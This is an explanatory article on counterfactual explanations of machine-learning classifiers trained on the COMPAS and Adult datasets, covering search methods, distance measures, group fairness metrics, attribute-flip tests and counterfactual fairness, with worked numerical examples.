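# Counterfactual explanations on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, and the bias they can encode

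## How counterfactual explanations work, and what the two datasets contain

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's details would have to differ for an algorithm to make the opposite decision. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) trained a model to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. The model classified an African-American woman over 45, with ten prior offences and a felony charge, as a future reoffender. The researchers' software, DiCE, then looked for altered versions of her record that the model would classify the other way, and it returned four. In one, she has nine priors and a misdemeanour charge. In two others, she has no priors, and either her sex changes to male or her race changes to Hispanic. The fourth changes only her race, to Caucasian.

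That last version is useless as advice, and a single explanation does not show whether any bias it reflects comes from the model, the data, the world or the search method. Perhaps the model learned to treat Black defendants worse than others with the same history. Perhaps the arrest records it learned from were already biased in that way, or life in Broward County differs so much by race that even accurate records would differ too. The software's search method may also have favored a change of race because it counted as a small change under its distance measure, and another program might have offered this woman a different explanation.

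Adult, a dataset of American incomes from the 1990s, raises the same puzzle. Mothilal and colleagues trained a second model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They then asked what changes would move the prediction above that amount for a single white 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. One of the four answers turned her into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Race, sex and age are protected attributes, meaning the law restricts unequal treatment based on them. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset were the most used in research on fair algorithms, so much of what researchers believe about biased explanations is based on Adult and COMPAS.

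Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining decisions this way in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A lender may not want to publish its algorithm, and a network with millions of parameters would mean little to a rejected applicant. So they suggested reporting one fact about how the algorithm behaves instead of disclosing it. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. That might help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or see what to change before applying again.

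A counterfactual explanation describes the model, so it can be correct even when the model is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts people for being Capricorns. If a lender held that belief, "you would have had the loan if you were a Capricorn" would be a correct explanation, whether or not Capricorns are more likely to repay their debts.

### The search for the nearest record

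Write x for the person's record, f for the trained model and y′ for the outcome the person wanted. The counterfactual is the record x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where d measures the distance between two records. Among all the records that the model classifies the desired way, the search looks for the one most like the original. Every feature that the search does not change keeps its old value. Nothing else in the record adjusts to the change, even where it would in life.

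This is model training turned around. Training holds the records fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the predictions fit. The search holds the weights fixed and adjusts one record until the prediction changes. Ordinary training software can therefore do the job, provided the condition f(x′) = y′ becomes a penalty, and Wachter and colleagues rewrite the problem as

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

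The number λ sets how much a wrong prediction counts relative to distance. When λ is small, the best x′ is almost identical to x and the prediction barely changes. As λ grows, the first term dominates, until only records with a prediction near y′ are worth considering. In practice, the search solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the result is close enough. It can get stuck at a record that beats all its near neighbours but isn't the nearest overall, so it is run from several random starting points and the best result is kept. In this literature, "closest" therefore usually means the closest record the search found.

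Mothilal and colleagues replaced the squared penalty above with a hinge loss, a penalty that falls to zero once the prediction clears a set margin on the right side. The squared penalty keeps pulling the prediction towards exactly 1, although a yes-or-no decision flips at 0.5, so it produces larger changes than the person needs. They also search for several counterfactuals at once and reward the set for being spread out. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero when the two are identical and approaches 1 as they separate. Because of this reward, the woman in the opening example got four rather different records instead of four near-copies. A final step undoes small numerical changes one by one, as long as the new classification holds.

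An advantage of counterfactual explanations is that anyone with access to the model can check them by feeding x′ into it and looking at the output. LIME, a widely used alternative, fits a simple linear model near the person's record and reports which features carry weight in it, but this simple model may not accurately reflect the original.

### What counts as close

The choice of counterfactual depends on the distance function d. A record mixes years, hours, counts and dollars with categories such as occupation and race, so whoever defines d has to decide how many years of age equal one change of occupation.

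Wachter and colleagues show that a poor choice of distance can produce an impossible counterfactual. They trained a small network on law-school data to predict first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and LSAT score, then asked what changes would have given each student an average predicted score. With raw squared differences as the distance, a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3 would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that ends around 4. Grade averages span a few points and LSAT scores span dozens, so even an absurd change in grade average added relatively little to the distance. With a better distance, the counterfactual for the same student and network left the grade average unchanged and raised the LSAT score to 34.9.

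The better distance divides each difference by a measure of how much the feature varies. The simplest such measure is the range, the largest value minus the smallest, which makes every feature run from 0 to 1. Wachter and colleagues recommend the median absolute deviation, or MAD. For feature k,

MAD_k = the median, over all people j, of |X_jk − median of X_k|,

and the distance adds up the scaled differences:

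d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k.

Five invented defendants show how far the two scalings can diverge. Say they have 0, 1, 2, 4 and 20 prior offences. The median is 2, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 18, and the median of those distances is 2. So the MAD is 2, while the range is 20, almost all of it due to one person. Wiping out ten priors costs 10/20 = 0.5 under range scaling and 10/2 = 5 under MAD scaling. (MAD has a failure of its own. If more than half the people share one value, as with capital gains, which most people never have, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the researcher has to put in some other number.)

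Measuring distance by adding absolute differences instead of squared ones also affects how many features change. With squares, two changes of one unit give a distance of 2 and a single change of two units gives 4, so the search favors small changes to many features. With absolute values, both distances are 2, and the search tends to change only the few features that move the prediction most per unit of distance. People find a short list of changes easier to understand.

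Categories such as race have no natural distance between them. When Wachter and colleagues coded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black and let the search treat it as a number, the search returned race values of 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search twice, with race held at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the closer result. Mothilal and colleagues give each category its own yes-or-no column and count the distance as 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. They considered assigning a smaller distance to changes to common categories than to rare ones, but decided against it because how common a degree is doesn't indicate how hard it is to earn.

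The 0-or-1 rule does not capture how difficult a change is. It assigns the same distance to going from a high-school diploma to a doctorate, from a high-school diploma to a year of college, and from Black to white. For the invented defendants, changing race adds a distance of 1, which is twice the distance for erasing ten priors under range scaling but a fifth of it under MAD scaling. Mothilal and colleagues average the distances over numerical and categorical features separately. Their COMPAS data has one numerical feature and four categorical ones, so a change of race adds only a quarter to the categorical distance. DiCE treats race like any other feature unless a user reweights or freezes it.

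### Adult

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, gave the Adult dataset to a public archive, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, in 1996. The archive's entry, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 people and 14 features, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the records to the 1994 Current Population Survey, a sample survey of households that the Census Bureau runs every month. Many people have thought the records came from the national census held every ten years, because the archive's entry gives the source as the "1994 Census database". Becker kept people over 16 who reported some working hours and more than a token income.

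The 14 features are age, type of employer, education (twice, as a category and as a number), marital status, occupation, family relationship, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, country of origin, and a survey weight. Researchers generally drop the weight. Like many other studies, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) also removed the 3,620 records with missing values, leaving 45,222. Some studies drop many more features; Mothilal and colleagues keep eight.

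The Adult dataset describes people's incomes, not decisions made by a bank or employer. Researchers treat a predicted income above $50,000 as the good outcome so that they have a target for counterfactual explanations.

### ProPublica's COMPAS file

The company Northpointe sold COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to courts and prisons as a tool for estimating how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The COMPAS recidivism score runs from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County used the scores mainly when deciding whom to release before trial.

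ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, built the COMPAS dataset to investigate whether the scores were fair to Black defendants, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the process. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded assessments from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. For the main comparison of errors, they kept the 7,214 defendants with at least two years of follow-up.

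The COMPAS label records rearrest. A defendant counts as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal violations. Someone who committed a crime but was not arrested counts as a non-recidivist. The share of recidivists is 45.1% in ProPublica's version of the data and 36.2% in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), which corrects an error in the cutoff dates.

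ProPublica's file has about fifty columns, many of them dates and case numbers. Studies usually keep age, sex, race, the number of prior offences and the degree of the current charge (felony or misdemeanour), and some add counts of juvenile offences. Much of the research uses a smaller version with 6,172 people, which leaves out defendants whose charge was more than 30 days before or after their COMPAS assessment. Recent studies still use the file, including *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which takes it as a case study.

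| | Adult | ProPublica's COMPAS file |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 48,842 | 7,214 |
| Records after the usual cleaning | 45,222 | 6,172 |
| Label | Income above $50,000 a year | Rearrest within two years |
| Share with that label, after cleaning | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Outcome that explanations aim for | Above $50,000 | No rearrest |
| Sex | 67% men | 81% men |
| Race | 86% white | 51% Black, 34% white |
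| Features in Mothilal and colleagues | Age, sex, race, marital status, education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours | Age, sex, race, prior offences, degree of charge |

### COMPAS the tool and models trained on COMPAS data

The explanations in this literature are of models that researchers trained themselves on PropPublica's file, not of the commercial COMPAS tool. Nobody has shown that the courts' software produces a counterfactual that changes a woman's race to white, though papers often write "on COMPAS" for short, which can give that impression.

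Northpointe's tool and the models that Mothilal and colleagues trained on COMPAS data have little in common beyond the county. Northpointe's scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias* that race is not one of the questions. Topics include whether a parent went to prison, how many friends use illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal. Northpointe told the reporters roughly what goes into the formula, including education and employment, but did not disclose the calculation. Mothilal and colleagues' models used five features, including race. Their neural network had a single layer of 20 hidden units, and the COMPAS training set held 1,443 records.

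The tool has no entry for race, so the statement "had this woman been Caucasian, the model would have classified her as low risk" has no direct counterpart in it. The tool could still be racially biased. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that it is difficult to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that omitting them reduces accuracy.

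A researcher could try to get closer by training a model to reproduce the tool's own scores, which are in the file. ProPublica did something similar when it fitted a regression to the scores. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, charge and later rearrest. The tool does not use race as an input, so race most likely helps to predict the scores because it is correlated with questionnaire answers that ProPublica did not have. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that, according to Northpointe, the file lacks several of the risk factors in the tool's formula. A model trained on that file may therefore depend directly on race where the original depends on something else, and a counterfactual explanation would describe that model rather than the original.

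Mothilal and colleagues' models classify 67% of test cases correctly, and by ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's split between low and higher risk was right for about 65% of defendants. This similarity doesn't show that the models behave like COMPAS, because two predictors can be equally accurate and still respond quite differently when one entry in a record changes.

### Three ways to compare groups

Researchers were measuring bias in predictions by comparing groups long before anyone looked for bias in counterfactual explanations. The group measures depend on how often a model predicts each outcome for each group and how often it is right, not on whether changing an entry in one person's record would change the prediction. A model can therefore have equal results across groups on all of these measures and still classify a particular woman differently if her recorded race is changed to "Caucasian".

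ProPublica's counts for COMPAS, the tool this time, are enough to work through the common measures. "Higher risk" covers the medium and high labels.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |

Here, Ŷ = 1 means a higher-risk label, Y = 1 means a rearrest, and A is the group. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A) to be the same for every group. The same share of each group must receive the label, regardless of how many are later rearrested. In Broward County, 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants received it.

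Equal error rates, or equalized odds, requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, A) to be the same in every group, both among people who were rearrested and among people who were not. This is the measure behind ProPublica's headline. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had labeled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had labeled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. On Adult, a positive prediction is the good outcome, so the harmful error is a false negative instead of a false positive.

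Calibration conditions on the score s instead of the outcome Y. It requires P(Y = 1 | s, A) to be the same in every group, and the strict version, for scores meant as probabilities, also requires it to equal s. A judge could then read a given score the same way for everyone. For a yes-or-no label, the corresponding requirement is equal predictive value, which means that a higher-risk label should come true equally often in each group. Northpointe based its defence on this requirement, in a technical report with "predictive parity" in its title. In ProPublica's counts, the higher-risk label came true for 63% of Black defendants who received it and 59% of white ones. These rates are not equal, but they are much closer than the error rates. The low-risk label was somewhat less reliable for Black defendants, since 35% of those who received it were rearrested, compared with 29% of white defendants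 who did.

Northpointe, now called Equivant, still keeps a summary of its case online. In this *Response to ProPublica*, the company criticizes the reporters for relying on statistics that ignore base rates, meaning the share of each group with the outcome. In the table, 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants were rearrested. Northpointe also complained that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positives. ProPublica had already tried counting only high scores, and the gap grew, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating.

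Both sides used the same counts, and better data could not have settled their disagreement over base rates. Among people labeled higher-risk, the odds of rearrest equal the odds in their whole group multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. If two groups have different overall odds of rearrest, a tool therefore cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values for the two groups, except in special cases, such as when it makes no false positives.

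The Broward figures follow this arithmetic. For Black defendants, the odds in the group were 1.06 and the ratio of the two rates was 1.61, which gives odds of 1.70, or a 63% chance of rearrest. For white defendants, the figures were 0.65 and 2.23, which give odds of 1.45, or 59%. The higher-score label raised the odds more for white defendants, but from a lower starting point. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concluded from the two ratios that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, which its own table contradicts. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) give the general results on when such criteria can hold together.

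Adult's label has the same problem. According to Ding and colleagues, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual incomes in the United States in 1994, but the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women.

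## Explanations that tell people to be of another race or sex

The four explanations for the Broward County woman with ten prior offences come from a table by Mothilal and colleagues that shows one person from each of three datasets. The table's rows for COMPAS and Adult are the best-known examples of counterfactual explanations that change someone's race or sex.

| Original record | Changes that reverse the prediction |
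|---|---|
| COMPAS: African-American woman over 45, 10 priors, felony charge | Race to Caucasian |
| | Priors to 0, sex to male |
| | Priors to 0, race to Hispanic |
| | Priors to 9, charge to misdemeanour |
| Adult: single white woman of 22, high-school education, service job with a private employer, 45 hours a week | Master's degree, age 65, married, male |
| | Doctorate, self-employed, age 34 |
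| | White-collar job, 33 hours, age 47, married |
| | Professional degree, 57 hours, married |

The researchers comment only briefly on these rows. They note that the woman in COMPAS cannot easily change her race or her charge, but they think the explanations still accurately show her the conditions under which she would have been out on bail, and also raise questions about racial bias in the model. They attribute the marriages in Adult to a correlation in the data between being married and having a higher income. But the table alone doesn't establish that the change of race reflects bias while the change of marital status reflects only a quirk of the data. The same kind of search produced both, and the model may have learned to use race from a correlation too.

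In *CounteRGAN*, Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2021) found that other search methods also produced counterfactuals that changed race and sex on COMPAS. They trained a neural network on 29 features from ProPublica's file, and it classified 70% of test cases correctly. One test case was a 24-year-old Black man with three priors, charged with possessing cannabis with intent to sell. The network estimated his probability of not reoffending at 0.36, and he needed 0.5 to be classified as unlikely to reoffend.

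The researchers compared four search methods. The first was the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues, and the second moves the record towards a typical member of the desired class. The other two use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces altered records while a second learns to tell them from real ones. One of these is a plain GAN, which generates a whole new record, and the other is the researchers' own method, CounteRGAN, which generates changes to the existing record. They also ran three of the four methods in a "black-box" version, which can query the classifier but has no access to its internals, for a total of seven counterfactuals for the same man.

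| Search | Age | Priors | Other changes | Probability of not reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 24 | 3 | | 0.36 |
| Gradient | 24 | −6 | | 0.99 |
| Typical member | 25 | 2 | | 0.50 |
| Plain GAN | 47 | −1 | Caucasian, female, misdemeanour, no cannabis charge | 0.87 |
| CounteRGAN | 30 | 1 | | 0.71 |
| Gradient, black-box | 24 | −6 | | 0.99 |
| Typical member, black-box | 26 | 2 | | 0.52 |
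| CounteRGAN, black-box | 36 | 2 | Caucasian, cocaine charge instead of cannabis | 0.54 |

(Four of the seven also change the number of days between arrest and screening, and three give the man a negative number of prior offences.)

Two of the seven records change his race to white, and one of those also changes his sex to female. Nemirovsky and colleagues conclude that the model "likely" holds unfair biases. They are less sure about the dataset, because the training sample could have been unbalanced by chance. They advise analysing complete datasets before drawing general conclusions.

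### When race changes along with other features

Concluding that a model discriminates by race because an explanation changes race means assuming that this change helped to reverse the prediction. In most of the rows above, several features change at once, and the table does not show which of these changes helped.

An invented model makes the problem easy to see. It gives each defendant the score

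z = −1 + 0.2 × (priors) + 0.5 × (felony) + 0.4 × (group B),

where "felony" and "group B" are 1 if they apply and 0 if they don't, and it flags anyone whose z is 0 or more. A woman in group B with ten priors and a felony charge has a score of 1.9. Change her priors to 0 and her sex to male, and the score falls to −0.1, so the model no longer flags her. That is a valid counterfactual, and it changes her sex, yet the formula has no term for sex at all. The priors did all the work.

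DiCE's change from female to male, alongside a drop from ten priors to none, may be the same kind of by-product. DiCE starts from random records, so an altered record can keep a value it happened to start with. It also favors differences among the four altered records. Two of this woman's records have zero priors, and making one male and the other Hispanic sets them apart. The final clean-up step restores only numerical features, so it never puts sex or race back. One prior fewer and a lesser charge were enough to reverse the woman's prediction, so she seems to have been close to the threshold, and removing all ten priors was probably enough by itself.

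Querying the model again with the priors still at zero but the sex changed back to female would show whether the change of sex affected the prediction. If the prediction returns to "will reoffend", the model uses sex, at least for records like the altered one. Otherwise, the change of sex was unnecessary. Mothilal and colleagues do not report this check for the rows in their table.

For the 24-year-old man, the black-box search for a typical member reached 0.52 by making him two years older and removing one prior. The black-box CounteRGAN also removed one prior, but it made him twelve years older and white, gave him a different charge and moved his screening date, and reached only 0.54. So he didn't need to change race to get the better prediction. Nemirovsky and colleagues write that changing his race contributed to reversing the prediction, but these numbers can't show that. The change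 of race may have helped a lot while the cocaine charge hurt, or it may have had no effect.

The black-box CounteRGAN could even change race when the classifier ignores it. Its generator learns to produce records that pass for real ones, and in this version each real record counts in proportion to the classifier's probability that the person will not reoffend. Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, the generator's records follow the distribution

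p(x) ∝ C(x) · p_data(x),

where C(x) is that probability and p_data is the distribution of real defendants. Now imagine a classifier that looks only at prior offences, in a place where white defendants have fewer of them on average. Weighting by C(x) favors people with few priors, so the population that the generator imitates is whiter than the real one. Altered records can then drift towards white even though race never affects a prediction. (In practice a penalty on large changes limits the drift.) The bias in such an explanation would come from the data and the search method, and the classifier would have no part in it beyond its use of priors.

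Another weakness of the plain GAN is that, on images of handwritten digits, it returned much the same picture whatever image it started from. If it did something similar on COMPAS, many defendants would get the same middle-aged white woman with a misdemeanour charge as their counterfactual, and the change of race would reveal little about how the classifier treated any of them. It is also odd that this search makes a man female to lower his predicted risk, while DiCE makes a woman male to lower hers. The two classifiers are different, so they could be using sex in opposite ways, but a simpler explanation would be that a change of sex had no effect.

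### When race is the only change

The first row of DiCE's table avoids all of this. The two records differ only in race, so the entry for race must have made the difference. This comparison is an attribute flip. In symbols, it asks whether

f(x with A = a′) ≠ f(x),

where A is the protected attribute and a′ is another value of it. The test takes two queries and needs no theory of how race affects people's lives. When the prediction changes, it proves that the model depends directly on the attribute for that record.

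One flip does not show where the dependence came from, and the dependence could even be noise because the training set is so small. It also does not show how the model treats other people, or even which group the model favors.

DiCE's documentation page *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* uses a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on Adult. The forest predicts an income above $50,000 for a married, self-employed salesman of 31 whose race the data give as "Other". Changing only his race to white moves the prediction below $50,000, but so does changing only his age to 32. The first change doesn't show that the model is biased against white men, any more than the second shows that it discriminates against people of 32. The man was either close to the threshold or in a part of the model where small changes to a record can change the prediction.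 He also comes from the forest's own training data, and forests tend to reproduce the labels of records they trained on, so almost any change to his record might have undone the prediction.

A prediction can depend on race without being discriminatory. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets out a common definition, on which a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if she is treated worse than others because of her race. Researchers rely on the same idea when they send employers similar résumés under different names and attribute a difference in interview offers to race. The DiCE woman's flip fits this definition fairly well, because the model gives her the worse prediction and would not have done so if her race entry had been "Caucasian". Since this was a research model and not the courts' tool, the flip supports only the claim that a court relying on the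 model would have treated her worse because of the race listed in her record.

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, proposed using counterfactuals to look for disparate treatment, where changing a protected attribute such as race or sex changes the decision. They trained a decision tree on the German credit dataset and found an explanation showing that a rejected woman would have had a different outcome had she been a man. Their later toolbox, described in *FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019), searches for counterfactuals that change at least one protected attribute. Under the rule in *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023), a model treats someone unfairly if it gives that person the undesirable label and at least one counterfactual explanation for them includes a change to a protected attribute.

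The word "includes" makes this rule too broad if explanations may contain unnecessary changes. In the invented model, "no priors and male" includes a change of sex, so under the rule the woman's treatment would count as unfair on grounds of sex, even though the model doesn't use sex. Goethals and colleagues therefore count only explanations that change the protected attribute and nothing else.

Their stricter rule misses some cases in which the model does depend on a protected attribute. For example, a person in group B with six priors and no felony has a score of 0.6. Moving them to group A lowers the score to 0.2, and the model still flags them. Changing them to "group A and four priors" lowers it to −0.2, and putting group B back raises it to 0.2. Those last two records differ only in group but get different decisions, so the model depends on group. A rule that accepts several changes,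 provided that undoing the protected one reverses the decision, would catch this case without wrongly counting the change of sex.

### When the explanation leaves race out

An explanation can also mislead when it doesn't include a change of race. The invented model adds 0.4 to the score of everyone in group B. Consider a person in group B with three priors and no felony. Their score is −1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 0, just high enough for a flag. With one prior fewer, it would be −0.2, and in group A, it would be −0.4. Either change would remove the flag, so whether the explanation reveals the added 0.4 depends on which change the search returns.

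| How the search works | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Distance is the number of changed features | A tie between "one prior fewer" and "group A" |
| Distance divides priors by their range of 38 and counts a change of group as 1 | "One prior fewer" |
| The user locks priors | "Group A" |
| The user locks priors and group | No counterfactual |

The range of 38 comes from Mothilal and colleagues' COMPAS data, where priors run from 0 to 38. On that scale, changing the count by one prior adds 1/38, or about 0.03, to the distance. A change of group is 38 times as far away, so the nearest counterfactual does not include it. In the last row, the only remaining feature is the charge, and changing it to a felony would raise the score. The model is the same in all four rows, so someone who saw only "one prior fewer" would be wrong to conclude that it ignores group membership.

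Sokol and colleagues concluded that their model's decision about one person in Adult was fair because their search found no explanation that changed a protected attribute. They had chosen a person whose survey weight was among the highest in the data, and whom the model had wrongly classified as a low earner. But one of the explanations they did find required a capital gain of $25,000 where the person had none, which suggests that the record was far from the threshold. A model could count race or sex against such a person and still give the same prediction if that attribute were changed.

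The same thing happens throughout the invented model. Among people in group B without a felony charge, only those with three or four priors get a different decision when their group changes. With fewer priors, the model flags nobody in either group, and with five or more it flags everybody. The 0.4 still applies to all of them. A reversed decision proves that the model depends on the attribute that was changed, but an auditor who can't see the score learns very little from an unchanged decision.

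Testing attributes one at a time can also miss a model's dependence on them. Goethals and colleagues point out that a model might reverse its rejection of a Black woman only if both her race and her sex were changed. Suppose the model rejects people who score above a threshold, her score is 0.5 above it, and her race and sex each add 0.3. Changing either one leaves her 0.2 above the threshold, while changing both puts her 0.1 below it.

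### How many predictions flip

Goethals and colleagues ran the test across whole datasets. They trained random forests with the protected attribute included, then used their own exhaustive search to change only that attribute for each person in the test data who had received the unfavourable prediction. An existing counterfactual method, NICE, generally found the same direction of bias but was worse at finding every case.

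On Adult, the forest would have predicted a high income for 13 of the women if they had been men, and for 1 of the men if he had been a woman. One would expect this direction, but the numbers are small. Adult contains about 16,000 women, so if the researchers tested the forest on a fifth of the data, as is common, it predicted low incomes for roughly 3,000 women. The 13 are fewer than one in 200 of those.

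Yet the forest predicted high incomes for 24.2% of men and 7.3% of women. The 13 flips can't account for most of that gap, which stayed at about 17 percentage points when the researchers retrained the forest without the sex feature. Most of the gap comes through other features, such as marital status. The flip count measures only the model's direct use of the sex feature.

The one man's case shows that, in a random forest, being male can raise one person's prediction and lower another's. The forest has no fixed weight for sex, whereas the invented formula always adds 0.4 for group B, so moving someone out of that group can only help them. Changing race also had effects in both directions in data on American law students, where 45 people of other races would have been predicted to pass the bar exam if they had been white, and 3 white people would have been predicted to pass if they had not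 been white.

Flips and group averages can suggest opposite biases. In data from a Portuguese school, the forest predicted above-average grades for 61.0% of boys and 56.6% of girls, so girls did worse overall. But the only flips were for three boys, who would have received the better prediction as girls. An auditor who looked only at flips would conclude that the model disadvantages boys.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, records the change in the score as well as the flip, which partly solves the problem of people far from the threshold. The method takes a person's record, sets the protected entries to those of the advantaged group, and computes

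Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′),

where s is the model's score and x′ is the changed record. In the invented model, Δ is 0.4 for everyone in group B, whether or not the decision changes. The method flags only the decisions that do change, and ranks them by the size of Δ so that human reviewers can start with the largest. On Adult, it resets sex, race and an indicator for being over 40 all at once, so a flagged decision depends on at least one of the three, but the flag alone does not show which.

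Barach also tested a simpler measure, the share of a prediction that a standard attribution method assigns to protected features. It was worse than chance at finding the decisions that flipped, with an area under the curve of 0.265 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while the size of Δ scored 0.963. Race can account for a large share of the score of someone far below the threshold without bringing them near a different decision, while a small contribution is enough to flip the decision for someone close to the threshold. But Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips, so the 0.963 shows only that large shifts in score go with flips, not whether flips are the right decisions to call biased.

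In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) used software to generate test cases for the Adult dataset and change only the sex in each. They then took 100 cases at random and adjusted by hand any other feature that should have changed with sex. One case was a Black cleaner who worked 80 hours a week and whose family relationship was "Husband". The model predicted a high income when his sex was male, but not when it was changed to female. However, the altered record described a female husband, a combination the researchers did not find in the data. When they changed "Husband" to "Wife", the model again predicted a high income.

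The simple flip wrongly indicated a difference in treatment in 20.4% of the cases where the comparison using these hand-adjusted records showed none, and it missed 27.5% of the cases where that comparison did show a difference. The cleaner's flip still proves that the model uses the entry for sex, since nothing else in the record changed. But it seems that a woman in his position would not have received a worse prediction.

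## Changing one entry in a record versus imagining a different life

When Yu and colleagues corrected their altered records by hand, they changed the cleaner from a husband to a wife but kept the job and the 80-hour work week. Yet someone who had lived as a woman might not have become a cleaner or worked such long hours.

The attribute flip for the woman from Broward County shows what the model predicts when her race entry reads "Caucasian" and her ten priors stay the same, not what it would have predicted if she had lived as a white woman. In that life, police might have stopped her less often, and she might have come to court with six priors or none.

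Researchers use the word "counterfactual" both for changing only the race entry in a defendant's record and for estimating what the whole record would have been had the defendant been of another race. Changing the entry requires only access to the model, but the estimate, called a causal counterfactual, requires a theory of how race affects arrests, charges and everything else in the record.

### A causal model with one equation

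In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) write such a theory as a structural causal model, a framework they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. V is the set of recorded features. U is the set of background factors, which are unrecorded and not caused by any recorded feature. F contains one equation per feature, which computes that feature from its causes. Researchers usually draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects.

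Imagine a county where police patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, so that everyone in group B picks up two more priors than they otherwise would:

priors = U + 2 × (group B)

Here U stands for everything else that leads to arrests. Take a woman in group B with four priors. The calculation begins by inferring her background factors from her record: 4 = U + 2, so her U is 2. It then changes the attribute, setting "group B" to 0. Finally it recomputes the rest of the record with her own U, which gives 2 + 0 = 2 priors. (Pearl's names for the three steps are abduction, action and prediction.)

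Her causal counterfactual is therefore a woman in group A with two priors, while her attribute flip is a woman in group A with four. In this county, a group A record with four priors belongs to someone whose U is 4 and who would have had six priors in group B. So the flip compares her with someone with a different background.

In real data, a record rarely determines a single value of U, so researchers use a probability distribution over the values that fit the record.

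### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if each person would get the same prediction in the actual world and in a world where they belonged to another group. Formally, for a person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. The subscript A←a′ means that the attribute is set to a′ and every feature that depends on it is recomputed. Both sides condition on the person's actual record, because that record is the evidence about their U.

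Published accounts sometimes confuse this definition with the attribute flip. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), for example, describes the definition as changing an attribute while keeping all others equal. But Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the attribute does not affect.

The two tests can give very different results in the invented county. One rule flags anyone with three or more priors, regardless of group. Another subtracts two priors for people in group B, then flags anyone who still has three or more.

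| Record | Rule that ignores group | Rule that subtracts two for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual: group B, 4 priors | Flag | No flag |
| Attribute flip: group A, 4 priors | Flag | Flag |
| Causal counterfactual: group A, 2 priors | No flag | No flag |

The rule that ignores group passes every flip test, but it is not counterfactually fair, because this woman would not have been flagged in group A. The rule that subtracts two is counterfactually fair for everyone, because it always compares the person's U with the threshold. However, it fails the flip test, and it treats a group A defendant with four priors worse than a group B defendant with the same number. Someone who defines discrimination as worse treatment because of race would object to the subtraction, even though it makes the rule counterfactually fair.

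Kusner and colleagues prove a general version with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers (U) have more accidents (Y) and prefer red cars (X). Members of one racial group (A) also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In equations, X = αA + βU and Y = γU. If the insurer predicts accidents from car colour alone, drivers in that group pay for their taste in cars. A linear regression on both colour and race gives

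Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU,

so the race term cancels out the part of X that race caused. Ordinary regression finds this correction with no fairness constraint at all.

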